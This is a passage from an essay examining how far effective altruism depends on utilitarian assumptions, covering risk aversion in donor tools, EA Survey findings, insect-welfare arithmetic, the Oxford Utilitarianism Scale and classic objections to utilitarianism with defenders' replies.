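A donor who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, by contrast, has more reason to fund C, because human extinction is one of them. So a risk-averse donor won't necessarily choose bednets.

Donor Compass has a setting for people who distrust optimistic scenarios. It counts a grant's possible results in full up to the 97.5th percentile, gives rapidly shrinking weight to those above it, and ignores the very best. When Rethink Priorities changed only this setting in the first example, the whole $10 million moved from Sentinel Bio to GiveWell. Sentinel Bio's score went from an enormous positive number to an enormous negative one, while GiveWell's fell only from 20,024 to 19,796 because its results vary little.

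The change of sign is suspicious because the setting trims the best results and leaves the worst in place. A grant with a small chance of doing immense good and a smaller chance of doing immense harm can therefore look harmful. The staff admit that the cut-off is a judgment call and that a different one would have changed the results. The example still shows that nearly all the value of such grants lies in a few very unlikely outcomes, and a donor has to decide how to treat them.

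Ignoring small chances altogether also creates a problem. If 10,000 foundations each funded a project like C, together they would cut the risk of extinction by about one in a thousand, which few people would call negligible. But each foundation would decline, because it would consider the chance from its own grant negligible. A foundation could instead judge what all the funders achieve together, but then it would have to consider C again, and it would need a rule for which funders to group together.

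Risk-neutral donors often argue that gambles average out. This is a good argument for malaria nets, because thousands of children each have a small chance of benefiting, so the total benefit is fairly predictable. It is weaker for extinction, because all the grants concern the same event, which either happens or doesn't.

### Which of these assumptions are utilitarian?

An assumption could be specifically utilitarian because every utilitarian has to accept it, or because nobody else can.

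| Assumption | Do utilitarians have to accept it? | Can others accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enough small benefits outweigh any large one | Yes | Yes, and prioritarians usually do |
| Animal wellbeing counts as much as equal human wellbeing | Yes, but they can disagree about how much wellbeing a hen has | Yes |
| Creating happy lives makes the world better | Classical utilitarians do, some others don't | Yes |
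| A gamble is worth its average outcome | No, though most of them do | Yes |

The assumption that benefits to different people can be added up without limit comes closest to being distinctively utilitarian. Utilitarians can't give it up, and many people reject utilitarianism because of it. But prioritarians share it, because they still add up benefits after giving more weight to those that go to worse-off people.

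Risk neutrality is less closely tied to utilitarianism than people tend to assume. The utilitarian criterion of rightness doesn't specify how to choose when nobody knows the outcomes. The risk report takes one of its models from the philosopher Lara Buchak, whose theory lets a rational person give extra weight to bad possibilities. A utilitarian could adopt that theory and still think that only total wellbeing matters.

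The four assumptions concern which outcomes are better and how to compare gambles, not which acts are right or wrong. A deontologist who would never lie or steal to raise money could accept all four and would then rank A, B and C as a risk-neutral classical utilitarian does. A utilitarian who was cautious about long shots might rank them differently from both. Someone's views on hens, future people and gambles are therefore a better guide to which cause she will favour than whether she is a consequentialist.

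Global health, animal welfare and reducing extinction risk depend on utilitarian assumptions to different degrees. A donor can choose global health without giving weight to animals, adding up gains across individuals, being risk-neutral, or counting people who may never exist. To put animal welfare first, she must give animals some weight and be willing to add up their gains. If she is risk-neutral, reducing extinction risk beats global health even when she counts only people alive today. The enormous estimates of its value depend on also counting people who may never exist.

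### Do effective altruists accept them?

Members of the movement are divided on the premises that make C attractive. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey* reports that 46% of members who answered in 2022 agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, while 37% disagreed. Respondents were also split on being roughly risk-neutral, even if this meant a higher chance of having no impact, with 37% agreeing and 41% disagreeing. Yet 66% were comfortable supporting projects with a low probability of a high impact. Many members are evidently willing to back some long shots without accepting that every gamble is worth its average outcome.

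In the 2024 survey, the average answer on both longtermism and risk neutrality was neutral, though answers on longtermism were split into two camps. Members who agreed with either idea tended to give AI risks a higher priority and global health a lower one, as one would expect from the arithmetic. But agreement was not strongly linked to how highly members rated biosecurity and nuclear security. They seem to support those causes largely for other reasons, such as fear of a pandemic or nuclear war in their own lifetimes.

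It is harder to tell whether support for AI safety reflects longtermism. One reader of the 2024 results asked why anyone would treat AI as a longtermist cause when so many members expect the danger within ten years. A survey researcher answered that respondents who rated AI safety highly also gave almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes. But that category included global catastrophic risks, so someone worried only about people alive today would have had to put AI there too. Stronger evidence is that members who agreed with the explicit statement about the long-term future also rated AI safety higher.

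The movement also did not arrive at its present mix of causes by comparing them on one scale. Rethink Priorities estimates that only 2% of the effort effective altruists put into setting priorities in 2025 went to comparing projects across causes. The rest went to choosing broad causes by rough criteria or finding the best projects within each. Its staff attribute this division partly to history, including which research was available and which cities early members lived in. These habits have little to do with any moral theory, and a utilitarian might well criticise them.

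### Insects

In September 2026 Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy undergraduate who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, published the essay "Insects Matter More Than People". He put the odds that insects can feel pain at over 50%. In *Insect Suffering Is The Biggest Issue In The World*, he grants that people have a strong intuition that insect suffering doesn't matter at all, but he blames it on bias and compares it to the intuitions of slave-owners.

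Bentham's Bulldog (2025) estimates in *Insect Suffering Is The Biggest Issue And What To Do About It* that about 600 billion insects die every second. He argues that if an insect's death involves only one 600,000th as much pain as a painful human death, insect deaths are as bad as a million painful human deaths every second. He adds that accepting this doesn't require believing that only pleasure and pain matter, which he doesn't believe himself.

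In *On insect death and the crisis of post-literacy*, Carl Beijer (2026) criticized the odds given for insects feeling pain. He pointed out that insects have no cerebral cortex, the part of the brain that mammals largely depend on to feel pain, and that an animal can react to an injury without feeling anything. He also said the essay ignored the scientific and philosophical literature and was typical of what people around the technology industry believe about intelligence and utilitarianism.

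The calculation still holds up if we doubt that insects feel pain. Even if the chance were only 1%, a risk-neutral person would count insect deaths as equivalent to 10,000 painful human deaths a second, while only about two people die each second from all causes. In *Ethics and Insecticide*, a debate transcript from Bet On It, one speaker uses this reasoning to argue that even a tiny chance that insects matter carries great weight, because human activity affects quadrillions of them. To avoid this conclusion, Beijer would have to put the odds at practically zero or reject one of the other premises.

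He could reject risk neutrality. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* reports that one kind of risk aversion makes people more inclined to help insects, while two other kinds make them less so. Someone who most wants to avoid the worst possible world will worry that insects are already suffering on a vast scale. Someone who most wants her money to achieve something will prefer to help chickens or people, because they are much more likely than insects to be able to suffer.

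The other premise is unlimited addition. The blog post *Insects are not moderately important* argues that "You cannot be moderate about insects," because they either count for practically nothing or dominate every decision. According to the post, each dollar given to charities that save human lives prevents about 14,000 years of insect life, because people take over land where insects would otherwise live. At $3,500 for each life saved, that is 49 million insect-years. If a year of insect life matters even a millionth as much as a year of human life, the effect on insects is roughly as important as the 50 years the person gains. Whether that effect is good or bad depends on whether insects' lives are worth living, and people who care about insects disagree about that. So Project A, which seemed to need no contested assumption, could affect insects more than it benefits the people it is meant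 to help.

Yet some people who work with insects are moderate about them. *Caring about bugs isn't weird* describes entomologists who still kill insects for research but choose the less unpleasant method and avoid killing more than they need to. Their concern limits how they treat the insects they deal with, but they don't multiply it by 600 billion a second and weigh the result against human lives. Only people who accept that enough small harms outweigh any large one are forced to choose between ignoring insects and putting them first.

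Most effective altruists don't accept the calculation's full implications either. In the 2022 survey, 56% agreed that ants are more than 10% likely to have experiences such as pain, and 32% put the probability above half. In a smaller survey a year later, members who were asked to divide the movement's resources gave an average of 5.1% to wild animals of every kind. The researchers estimated that about 28% of members would give them nothing.

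## How many effective altruists are utilitarians, and what does that show?

Most effective altruists choose utilitarianism when surveyed about which moral theory they favour, though most don't accept the conclusion of the insect calculation. Some people take the survey results as proof that the movement depends on utilitarianism. To judge that argument, we need to know how reliable the results are and whether members' views can show what the movement requires.

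### What members say about themselves

In 2017 the organisers of the annual EA Survey asked members, "What moral philosophy, if any, do you lean towards?" MacAskill reports that 52.8% chose utilitarianism, 12.6% some other form of consequentialism, 5.2% virtue ethics and 3.9% deontology. The other 25.5% had no opinion or didn't know the terms. Gertsch (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, reports that the answers were much the same in 2015, when 56% chose utilitarianism.

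Dullaghan (2019), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, reports that 80.7% of 2,513 respondents identified with consequentialism, compared with 65.4% two years earlier. All four answers in the 2019 results were moral theories, so the 2019 percentages leave out anyone with no opinion, and the figures are easier to compare if we leave such people out of the earlier surveys too. Dullaghan doesn't say in the text how many of the consequentialists were utilitarians, so the table uses Panickssery's figure of 70% of all respondents, from *Just say no to utilitarianism*.

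| Among respondents who chose a theory | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 73% | 71% | about 70% |
| Other consequentialism | 17% | 17% | about 11% |
| Virtue ethics or deontology | 10% | 12% | about 19% |

The share of utilitarians hardly changed, and the share of consequentialists fell. The 2019 figures seem to be the latest. The organisers have little space in the questionnaire, and in 2024 they reported members' politics and diets but not their moral theories.

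Respondents chose to take part, and the organisers advertise the survey mainly through the movement's own channels. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* shows that in 2020, 23% of respondents came through 80,000 Hours, 20% through the online EA Forum, and 15% through local groups. Someone who quietly gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities may never see the link. In 2019 Dullaghan also excluded about 360 people who did not accept the movement's basic ideas or the label "effective altruist". This rule would leave out a Catholic donor who likes the ideas but not the label.

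A survey could overstate the share of effective altruists who are utilitarians. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10,000 effective altruists, and 70% of the 2,500 who take the survey are utilitarians. If only 40% of the other 7,500 are, the true share is 47.5%, less than a majority. Nobody knows whether those who don't take the survey differ that much from those who do, because there is no complete list of members to compare the sample with.

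Respondents may also use the labels loosely. MacAskill learned that one of them thought "utilitarianism" meant any moral theory that can be represented by a utility function, which assigns a number to each option. By that standard, someone who gives enormous weight to keeping promises could be a utilitarian. When a reader asked how the 2019 survey defined the theories, Dullaghan replied that respondents had picked from a fixed list and that he couldn't say what they meant by their answers.

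People can also lean towards a theory without accepting it. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) cites research showing that people without philosophical training who endorse utilitarian principles in the abstract don't tend to reject the opposing deontological ones. Some leaders of effective altruism, including MacAskill and Toby Ord, don't identify as utilitarians, according to the blog post *Welfarist, Maximizing Consequentialism*.

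Question wording also affected what members said about obligation. In 2015, 42% of respondents described effective altruism as both an opportunity and an obligation, 34% as an opportunity and 21% as an obligation. In 2017 the organisers replaced "both" with "moral duty", which helps explain why 56.5% then described it as a duty or obligation. Gertsch notes that about as many people chose "moral duty" as had chosen "both" two years earlier, which would leave only about 14% for "obligation". Several readers and a member of the survey team said they couldn't see the difference between a duty and an obligation. The share who called effective altruism only an opportunity was steadier, at a little over a third.

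### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Psychologists can avoid the problem of labels by asking people about particular moral judgments. For years they mostly used cases in which you can save five people by killing one, for example by pushing him off a footbridge. People willing to push tended to score higher on measures of psychopathy, which is surprising if they were reasoning from equal concern for everyone.

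Kahane and colleagues explained this by separating two ways in which utilitarians depart from ordinary morality. Utilitarians accept *instrumental harm*, which means harming some people to help others more. They also believe in *impartial beneficence*, which means promoting everyone's wellbeing equally, even at great cost to oneself. The footbridge case tests only attitudes to instrumental harm, which a psychopath can accept without caring about strangers.

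To measure the two separately, the team collected 94 statements and showed them to eleven philosophers, including Peter Singer and some opponents of consequentialism. They kept 77, some reworded, and asked 960 people online to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. They then shortened the list using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers tend to go together.

The final questionnaire, *OUS English Original*, has nine statements. Five measure impartial beneficence, such as the statement that failing to help someone is just as wrong as actively harming them. Four measure instrumental harm, such as the statement that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. Researchers average each group of answers separately. If Mara answers 6, 6, 5, 7 and 6 to the first group and 1, 2, 2 and 1 to the second, she scores 6 for impartial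 beneficence and 1.5 for instrumental harm. A single average of all nine answers would be 4, the midpoint of the scale, and would hide her strong views on both.

People like Mara are common. Nintil's *A breakthrough in moral psychology* gives the correlation between impartial beneficence and instrumental harm scores as 0.14, so one score explains only about 2% of the variation in the other. Kahane and colleagues found that people with more empathy scored higher on impartial beneficence but lower on instrumental harm. Among moral philosophers, however, the two scores were closely linked, perhaps because people who adopt a theory explicitly try to accept all of its implications. In a blog post for Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, the scale's creators wrote that only a tiny minority of the general population score high on both.

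### How effective altruists score

If the movement appealed only to people who believe in impartial beneficence, we would expect its members to have roughly average views on instrumental harm. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* by giving the scale to 119 people who called themselves effective altruists, 65 who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 members of the general population with similar demographics.

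Effective altruists scored highest on impartial beneficence, and the organ donors also scored above the general population. But effective altruists were more accepting of instrumental harm than either other group. *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes similar research on people who have taken Giving What We Can's pledge. They too scored higher than comparable people on impartial beneficence, and Law and colleagues report some evidence that they also scored higher on instrumental harm.

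So members who call themselves utilitarians aren't only using the word loosely. But they can be more accepting of instrumental harm than other people and still oppose it on average. If the general population averaged 2.5 and effective altruists 3.5 (invented figures), both groups would still disagree with the statements on balance. The organ donors made a large sacrifice for a stranger, and earlier research found that such donors were no more willing than other people to accept instrumental harm. Strong impartial concern can therefore exist without the rest of utilitarianism.

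These studies can't show whether members thought this way before they joined. Another group of psychologists gave 259 Americans outside the movement a short description of effective altruism and asked whether they agreed with it. Two traits predicted agreement. *Expansive altruism* is a willingness to use your own money or time to help others, even distant strangers. *Effectiveness-focus* is a preference for the option that helps most, even when it seems unfair or you feel drawn to another.

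| Correlation with | Expansive altruism | Effectiveness-focus |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with effective altruism | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Impartial beneficence | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Instrumental harm | 0.02 | 0.34 |

Expansive altruists were no more willing than anyone else to accept instrumental harm, but people who focused on effectiveness were somewhat more willing. This makes sense, because helping ten people instead of one and harming one person to save five both involve letting numbers override sympathy for an individual. But the correlation was 0.34, which leaves almost 90% of the variation unexplained, so many people who want their donations to do the most good reject instrumental harm.

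The researchers dropped questions that didn't predict interest in effective altruism, so they may have overstated how well the two traits predict it. This is less of a problem for the correlations with the Oxford scale, because they didn't use that scale to choose their questions.

In the forum discussion *Personality traits associated with being involved in EA*, one of the EA Survey's researchers distinguished between tending to think in a utilitarian way and explicitly accepting utilitarianism. He expected effective altruists to have the tendency, but did not think this implied much about whether people with other philosophies could be effective altruists.

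### From membership to dependence

About 170 people in the 2017 survey chose virtue ethics or deontology. If effective altruism logically required utilitarianism, all of them would be contradicting themselves. But people often hold inconsistent beliefs, so the survey can't show whether effective altruism requires utilitarianism. That depends on how effective altruism is defined.

The same surveys show other large majorities. In 2019, 86% of respondents were atheist, agnostic or otherwise not religious, compared with 80.7% who were consequentialists. This doesn't show that effective altruism depends on atheism, because a Christian can have Christian reasons to give effectively. Similarly, 72% were on the political left or centre-left, but a conservative can also pay for malaria nets.

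A defender of the inference could reply that a moral theory is different, because it can be someone's reason for joining. Kahane and colleagues say that utilitarians have only ever been a tiny minority of people, so their majority in this movement needs an explanation. Perhaps deontologists and virtue ethicists have considered the arguments for giving effectively and found that they need utilitarian premises. That would be evidence that effective altruism depends on utilitarianism for its justification.

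Effective altruism could have a utilitarian majority even if the arguments for effective giving worked equally well on other theories. Utilitarians think helping others should be their main concern, so those who hear about effective altruism have an obvious reason to join. A deontologist may agree with the arguments but have other duties competing for her time. Many early members were philosophers in Oxford who had read Singer, and people tend to recruit friends who think as they do. Some members may also have become utilitarians after joining.

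Researchers could learn more by following people over time. The EA Survey team has already compared how individual members described their politics in 2022 and 2024, and it could do the same for their moral theories. Suppose Mara is a utilitarian who gives to a malaria charity every month. If she reads Scanlon, becomes a contractualist and keeps giving, her commitment to the charity evidently didn't depend on utilitarianism. If most people who gave up utilitarianism also stopped giving, that would be better evidence that utilitarianism had been their reason. Even then, they might have overlooked a good non-utilitarian argument for giving.

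### How a majority can set the agenda

Utilitarians can still shape what the movement does. Suppose the ten staff of a research group, seven of them utilitarians, vote on which five of ten proposed studies to carry out. If the seven all vote for the same five, those studies win, and the other three researchers may get none of the studies they wanted. The group's research would then depend on utilitarians, though hiring different people could change that.

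MacAskill's account suggests that effective altruists' values limit what the movement works on. He thought members were unlikely to fund art or biodiversity for its own sake, or to correct an injustice if they could do more good by leaving it alone. Since he based his definition of effective altruism on what members already did, he might have defined it to treat nature as valuable in itself if more of them had been environmentalists. Members' values therefore affected the definition, though they didn't make utilitarianism part of it.

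Effective altruists have different priorities even though most lean towards utilitarianism. In the 2017 survey, just over half of respondents leaned towards utilitarianism, while 41% named extreme poverty as a top priority, 16% named AI and 10% animal welfare. Panickssery, who rejects utilitarianism, thinks its popularity among members is unimportant for now because their shared conclusions fit most moral views. He worries about what would happen if the theory seriously conflicted with people's rights.

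One commenter on his post argued that utilitarianism is the foundation of the movement's best qualities. The commenter thought only utilitarians could justify certain practices, such as measuring health programmes in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a unit that combines years of life lost with years lived in poor health. Another reader replied that people with other theories can use DALYs too, but weight them differently. For example, a follower of the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off, would care more about averting DALYs among the poorest patients.

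The reply is right, but the follower of Rawls needs to know who those patients are. Suppose one programme averts 1,000 DALYs, 900 of them among the very poor, and another averts 1,100, only 200 of them among the very poor. A utilitarian analyst has no reason to publish more than the two totals, and anyone who read only those would choose the second programme. The follower of Rawls would probably choose the first, but she could do so only if someone had recorded who benefits.

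## What are the main objections to utilitarianism, and how do its defenders reply?

A utilitarian analyst needs to know only the total benefit of a health programme, while a follower of Rawls wants to know who benefits. Several well-known objections to utilitarianism come from this difference. Others concern what a utilitarian must be willing to do, or give up, to increase the total. Critics usually support these objections with a *counterexample*, a case in which the theory's verdict seems plainly wrong.

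Defenders have four kinds of reply. The online textbook that includes *Types of Utilitarianism* applies them to one objection after another, for instance in its chapter *The Demandingness Objection*:

- *Accommodate the intuition*: argue that a careful utilitarian would reach the ordinary verdict too, once she counts all the consequences.
- *Debunk the intuition*: explain why people would feel this way even if the feeling were mistaken.
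- *Show that rivals share the problem*: argue that other theories have implications at least as hard to accept.
- *Bite the bullet*: accept the unwelcome verdict and argue that the theory is worth the price.

Defenders tend to accommodate everyday cases and save the other replies for cases that critics have designed to make accommodation impossible.

### The surgeon and the five patients

The standard counterexample comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Five patients will soon die unless they get organ transplants. Chuck, a healthy man, comes in for a check-up, and his organs match all five. If the surgeon kills him and transplants his organs, five people live and one dies, so a utilitarian seems to have to approve. Almost everyone else thinks it would be murder, because Chuck has a right not to be killed.

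A utilitarian can answer that the surgeon would be reckless. If the story got out, people would avoid hospitals and some would die of untreated illness. Suppose there is a 1% chance of that, and it would lead to 1,000 deaths. The killing would then cause 10 deaths on average through lost trust, which is more than the net gain of 4 lives.

Bernard Williams, who argued against utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), distrusted replies like this one. He thought the side effects that utilitarians predict are mostly guesses, which hardly anyone would accept if they didn't lead to the respectable answer. A critic can also change the case so that the surgeon knows nobody will ever find out.

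The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare had a better reply, based on two levels of moral thinking. At the *intuitive* level, people follow simple principles they learned when young, such as that doctors must not harm their patients, and feel guilty if they break them. At the *critical* level, people use utilitarian reasoning to decide which principles to teach and what to do when principles conflict. Like other utilitarians who separate the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure, Hare thought people do more good if they mostly stay at the intuitive level.

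Suppose 100 surgeons each become convinced that secretly killing one person would save five, and only 10 of them are right. Those 10 save a net 40 lives. The other 90 each kill someone without saving anyone, so the group does worse by 50 lives than if all of them had refused to consider it. No surgeon can tell whether she is one of the 10. A two-level utilitarian therefore wants surgeons who would never kill a patient, and expects decent people to recoil from the idea.

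This reply explains our horror at Thomson's case without treating that horror as evidence about the rare surgeon who is right. Rosenqvist (2020), in *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, adds that people often imagine the wrong case without noticing. We are told that the surgeon is certain of success, but we may still picture and judge an ordinary surgeon who could bungle the operation or go to prison.

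Some people will imagine the case carefully and still think the killing wrong. Hare can only reply that a surgeon who really did know all the consequences would act rightly, though we should bring up surgeons who would never do it. Other utilitarians try to avoid this conclusion by adopting *rule utilitarianism*, the view that an act is right if it follows the rules that would do the most good if people generally adopted them. J. J. C. Smart, the defender in the 1973 book, called this "rule worship", because someone who values a rule for making people happier has no good reason to keep it when she knows that breaking it would make them happier.

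Utilitarians also challenge deontologists. If a gang will murder five people tomorrow unless you murder one today, most deontologists say you must not kill the one, although more people's rights will then be violated. This is called the *paradox of deontology*: if the constraint against murder protects something so important, why may nobody break it once to prevent five breaches? Robert Nozick, who believed in constraints, raised the puzzle himself, and Samuel Scheffler later pressed it hard.

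Deontologists reply that a constraint limits what each of us may do and does not set a goal for the world. Mara should not betray a friend to stop five strangers from betraying theirs. But suppose you poisoned five people yesterday and can now save them only by killing Chuck for his organs. If you kill him, you will have murdered one person instead of five, yet killing him still seems wrong. So the constraint can't be a rule to minimize the murders you commit either. Frances Kamm answers that people have a higher moral status if nobody may kill them for the benefit of others than if such killing is allowed. The five victims could object that this status did them little good. The deontologist's position is odd, since a kind onlooker might hope for one death instead of five, but it isn't contradictory.

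She has a further difficulty if killing Chuck would save a million people. If she still forbids it, she must forbid it for a billion. If she allows it, she has to say where between five and a million the constraint stops applying, and any exact figure looks arbitrary. This difficulty is less serious than utilitarians often suggest. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, yet some men are bald. Utilitarians who count knowledge and friendship as parts of wellbeing can't say exactly how much pleasure each is worth, either.

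### Separate lives

Going to the dentist is sensible because a little pain now prevents more pain later. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning across different people, accepting pain for one person if it prevents more pain for others. Rawls objected that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." Nozick argued that the person who suffers at the dentist is compensated by the later benefit, while Chuck gets nothing in return for his organs and has only one life.

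The five patients could each say the same about their own lives. Anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor also accepts that it can be right to make one person worse off for another's benefit. So Chuck's lack of compensation isn't enough by itself to support the objection.

Some utilitarians argue that Chuck would have agreed in advance to a policy of killing one person to save five. If all six people had to choose before knowing which of them would be healthy, the policy would give each a 5 in 6 chance of living, compared with 1 in 6 without it. But Chuck never made that agreement, and someone who would have accepted a favourable bet doesn't owe the stake if nobody offered it.

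Another version of the complaint is that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable containers of happiness. Imagine that Mara has one dose of antivenom and two strangers with snakebites, equally young and healthy. The total is the same whichever of them she saves, so it may seem that a utilitarian should feel as indifferent as she would between a £20 note and two tens. In *The Alienation Objection*, Chappell replies that total wellbeing matters only because each individual does. On his view, Mara should feel torn, and whichever stranger she saves, she should regret her choice for the other's sake. This answers the complaint, since a mother who could rescue only one of her two children would not think of either as replaceable.

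The objection is stronger when many tiny benefits compete with one large one, as when millions of football fans compete with Jones. Parfit argued that we should add up benefits even in these cases. He considered the principle that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. If we apply this principle once for each member of a community of 1,051,201 people, everyone gains a year. If we had chosen the minutes every time, each person would have gained a minute from each of the other 1,051,200 choices, which comes to two years, since a year contains 525,600 minutes. Following the principle therefore leaves everyone worse off.

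An opponent can answer that in the repeated case everyone who gives up a year gets two back, so nobody bears an uncompensated loss. In the single case, one person loses a year and the others gain a minute each. Parfit thought a basic moral principle should not give different answers in the two cases. Someone who takes Rawls's objection seriously thinks it should, because the person who loses a year in the single case is not compensated within their own life.

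### The utility monster

Nozick also imagined *utility monsters*, creatures that gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism seems to require the rest of us to give them everything we have, because that would increase total utility.

Real people are not like the utility monster, because they get less from each extra pound. A first £1,000 might buy food and a tenth £1,000 a better sofa, so a utilitarian will usually want to move money from rich to poor. Parfit argued that we can't really imagine the monster. If feeding it does more good than relieving billions of starving people, its life must be millions of times as good as any life we know. We have no idea what that would be like, so our reaction to the case is weak evidence against utilitarianism.

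Ponthiere (2024), in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, replies that the monster doesn't need a wonderful life. It needs only to gain more from each *extra* resource than others do. Suppose A and B share a cake of 101 slices. B's wellbeing is the square root of the number of slices he eats, and A's is ten times the square root of the number she eats. The total is highest when A gets 100 slices and B gets one:

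| Division of the cake | A's wellbeing | B's wellbeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 71 | 7 | 78 |
| 100 slices for A, 1 for B | 100 | 1 | 101 |

Suppose that A also has a painful illness that lowers her wellbeing by 200 however much she eats. She is far worse off than B, but the best division is the same, since an extra slice still helps her as much as before. We can imagine a person like that, so Parfit's reply fails against this kind of monster.

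The sick version is also less objectionable. Giving most of the cake to someone in great pain doesn't look monstrous, and many critics of utilitarianism would do the same. Prioritarians would give A even more than a utilitarian would, because she is worse off. Someone who applied Rawls's rule of giving absolute priority to the worst off directly to wellbeing would give her every slice. (Rawls himself compared people by goods such as income.)

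Ponthiere argues that large groups of people with much longer lives could act as a collective monster, because someone who can spread resources over more years can receive more before extra resources do little good. Suppose 90 people live for 1,000 years and 10 live for 50, and each person's wellbeing in a year is the square root of their consumption that year. Total wellbeing is highest when everyone consumes the same amount per year, which gives each short-lived person only about a twentieth of an equal share over a lifetime. Ponthiere finds that result at odds with common moral intuition, but says the strength of the objection depends on what we count as an unacceptable seizure of resources. In my example, equal consumption per year seems fair, though the short-lived might reasonably want something extra for dying early.

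### George and Jim

Williams's own objection uses two stories. In the first, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job is straining the family, which includes small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the post will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal.

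Jim, a visitor to a South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim, as an honoured guest, shoots one himself. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty.

Williams expected a utilitarian to say that George should obviously take the job and Jim should obviously shoot. He thought the answer about George was wrong and the answer about Jim probably right. But as Venkatesh (2024) emphasises in *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, his real concern was how a utilitarian reaches these answers. Williams believed that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and a utilitarian can't give that idea any basic importance. She would consider Jim's refusal about as bad as shooting all twenty villagers himself, since the same people die.

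Williams used *commitments* to mean the projects that a person's life is about, such as a cause, a career or another person. A utilitarian must treat her own commitments as one source of satisfaction among everybody's, and must drop them whenever doing so would produce more total satisfaction. The total depends largely on what other people, such as Pedro or the zealous chemist, plan to do. Williams thought that living like this would alienate people from their own actions and convictions, and attack their integrity in the literal sense of wholeness.

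Williams argued that utilitarians cannot easily count George's guilt, even though it might tip the calculation against taking the job. If taking the job is right by utilitarian standards, then guilt about taking it is irrational by those standards, and counting irrational feelings causes trouble in other cases. Suppose a million prejudiced people each lose 1 unit of happiness from knowing that a harmless minority lives among them, and that each of the minority's thousand members would lose 500 units if expelled. If the prejudice counts, expulsion gains 1,000,000 units and loses only 500,000. A utilitarian who refuses to count the prejudice because it is irrational should also refuse to count George's guilt.

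Railton (1984) gives a better reply in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, comparing two husbands. John explains his devotion to his wife Anne by saying that people should help where they are well placed to, and that he knows her needs better than anyone. Anne might well be hurt to hear this. Juan says he loves his wife Linda and likes doing things for her. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could help, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that people who try to save the world alone burn out.

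John is close to what Railton calls a *subjective consequentialist*, who tries to work out the best act each time and do it. An *objective consequentialist* uses the theory as a criterion of rightness but not as a decision procedure. Juan may be a *sophisticated consequentialist*, who wants his life to do as much good as it can but doesn't try to do the most good with every act. He acts out of love, and would change his life only if he came to think it morally indefensible.

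Railton accepts that someone like Juan will sometimes knowingly do the wrong thing. Juan and Linda work in different cities and meet every other week. One week she is feeling low, and he makes an extra trip to see her, though the fare would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to dig a well. The trip is wrong by a consequentialist standard. But if Juan were the kind of person who could stay at home, he might be colder and more cynical, and might do less good over his lifetime. In that case, he should keep the character that leads him to make the trip.

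Critics find this incomplete. Michael Stocker criticized theories that separate the reasons people believe in from the reasons they act on. Caring about a friend seems the right reason to visit him in hospital, and more than a useful habit. Chappell can agree, since he holds that each particular person's good is a basic reason in its own right. That helps with friends but less with George, whose commitment is to a cause. *Feeling Utilitarian* argues that Railton paid too little attention to moral psychology, and that Mill's remarks contain the beginnings of a better answer.

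Venkatesh restates the objection as a problem about what a utilitarian can think. Someone with a commitment can't regard it impartially or as dispensable. A person who accepts utilitarianism has to regard all her projects in both ways, so she can't have commitments. Juan would give up his way of life if he thought it did less good than another, so by this standard he isn't committed to Linda either. Utilitarians could avoid the objection by saying that their theory tells people not to believe it, but Venkatesh doubts this and prefers to argue that we should do without commitments in Williams's sense.

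Venkatesh (2022) argues in *Against commitment* that several attractive non-utilitarian principles, like utilitarianism, require people to treat their projects as dispensable. Under a duty of rescue, for example, a violinist who passes Singer's drowning child on the way to the concert that would make her career must be ready to miss it. Venkatesh thinks such conflicts are common because everybody's projects depend on the work of many other people. He adds that holding on to a project regardless of how it affects others is itself a form of alienation from them.

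The argument works well against Williams's claim that commitments must be indispensable, but it does less to defend impartiality. The duty of rescue lets the violinist care more about her own career than about a stranger's when no one's life is at stake, whereas a utilitarian must weigh the two careers equally when deciding what is best.

Venkatesh also shows that a utilitarian George could refuse the job in more cases than Williams supposed. If his campaigning would do 5 units of good a year for the next 40 years, and he could not keep it up while working in the laboratory, taking the job has to do more than 200 units of good to be worth it. George might then be right to refuse. But he would be refusing because of a calculation, and Williams thought that George's opposition to the weapons should be enough.

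### How much can morality ask?

The price of a restaurant dinner would buy several bednets, each of which protects two children from malaria for about two years. The children gain far more than the diner, so by a maximising utilitarian's standard the dinner is wrong, and next week's dinner will be too. Most people think that giving away a large part of one's income is good but goes beyond the call of duty, a category that maximising utilitarianism doesn't have.

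Utilitarians can soften this demand a little. People who never rest or enjoy themselves tend to give up, and their example puts others off. But *The Demandingness Objection* concedes that most of us could do much more before that happened. Railton replies that how much an individual must do depends on the state of the world and on what others do. If a flood does £10 million of damage and 100 people are willing to pay for repairs, each must pay £100,000. If 100,000 people share the cost through their taxes, each pays £100, and nobody has to disrupt his life. A utilitarian should therefore put much of her effort into building institutions that share costs in this way. This makes the demands easier to meet, but only if other people cooperate. Even if everyone did, the demands of helping people in the far future could remain heavy.

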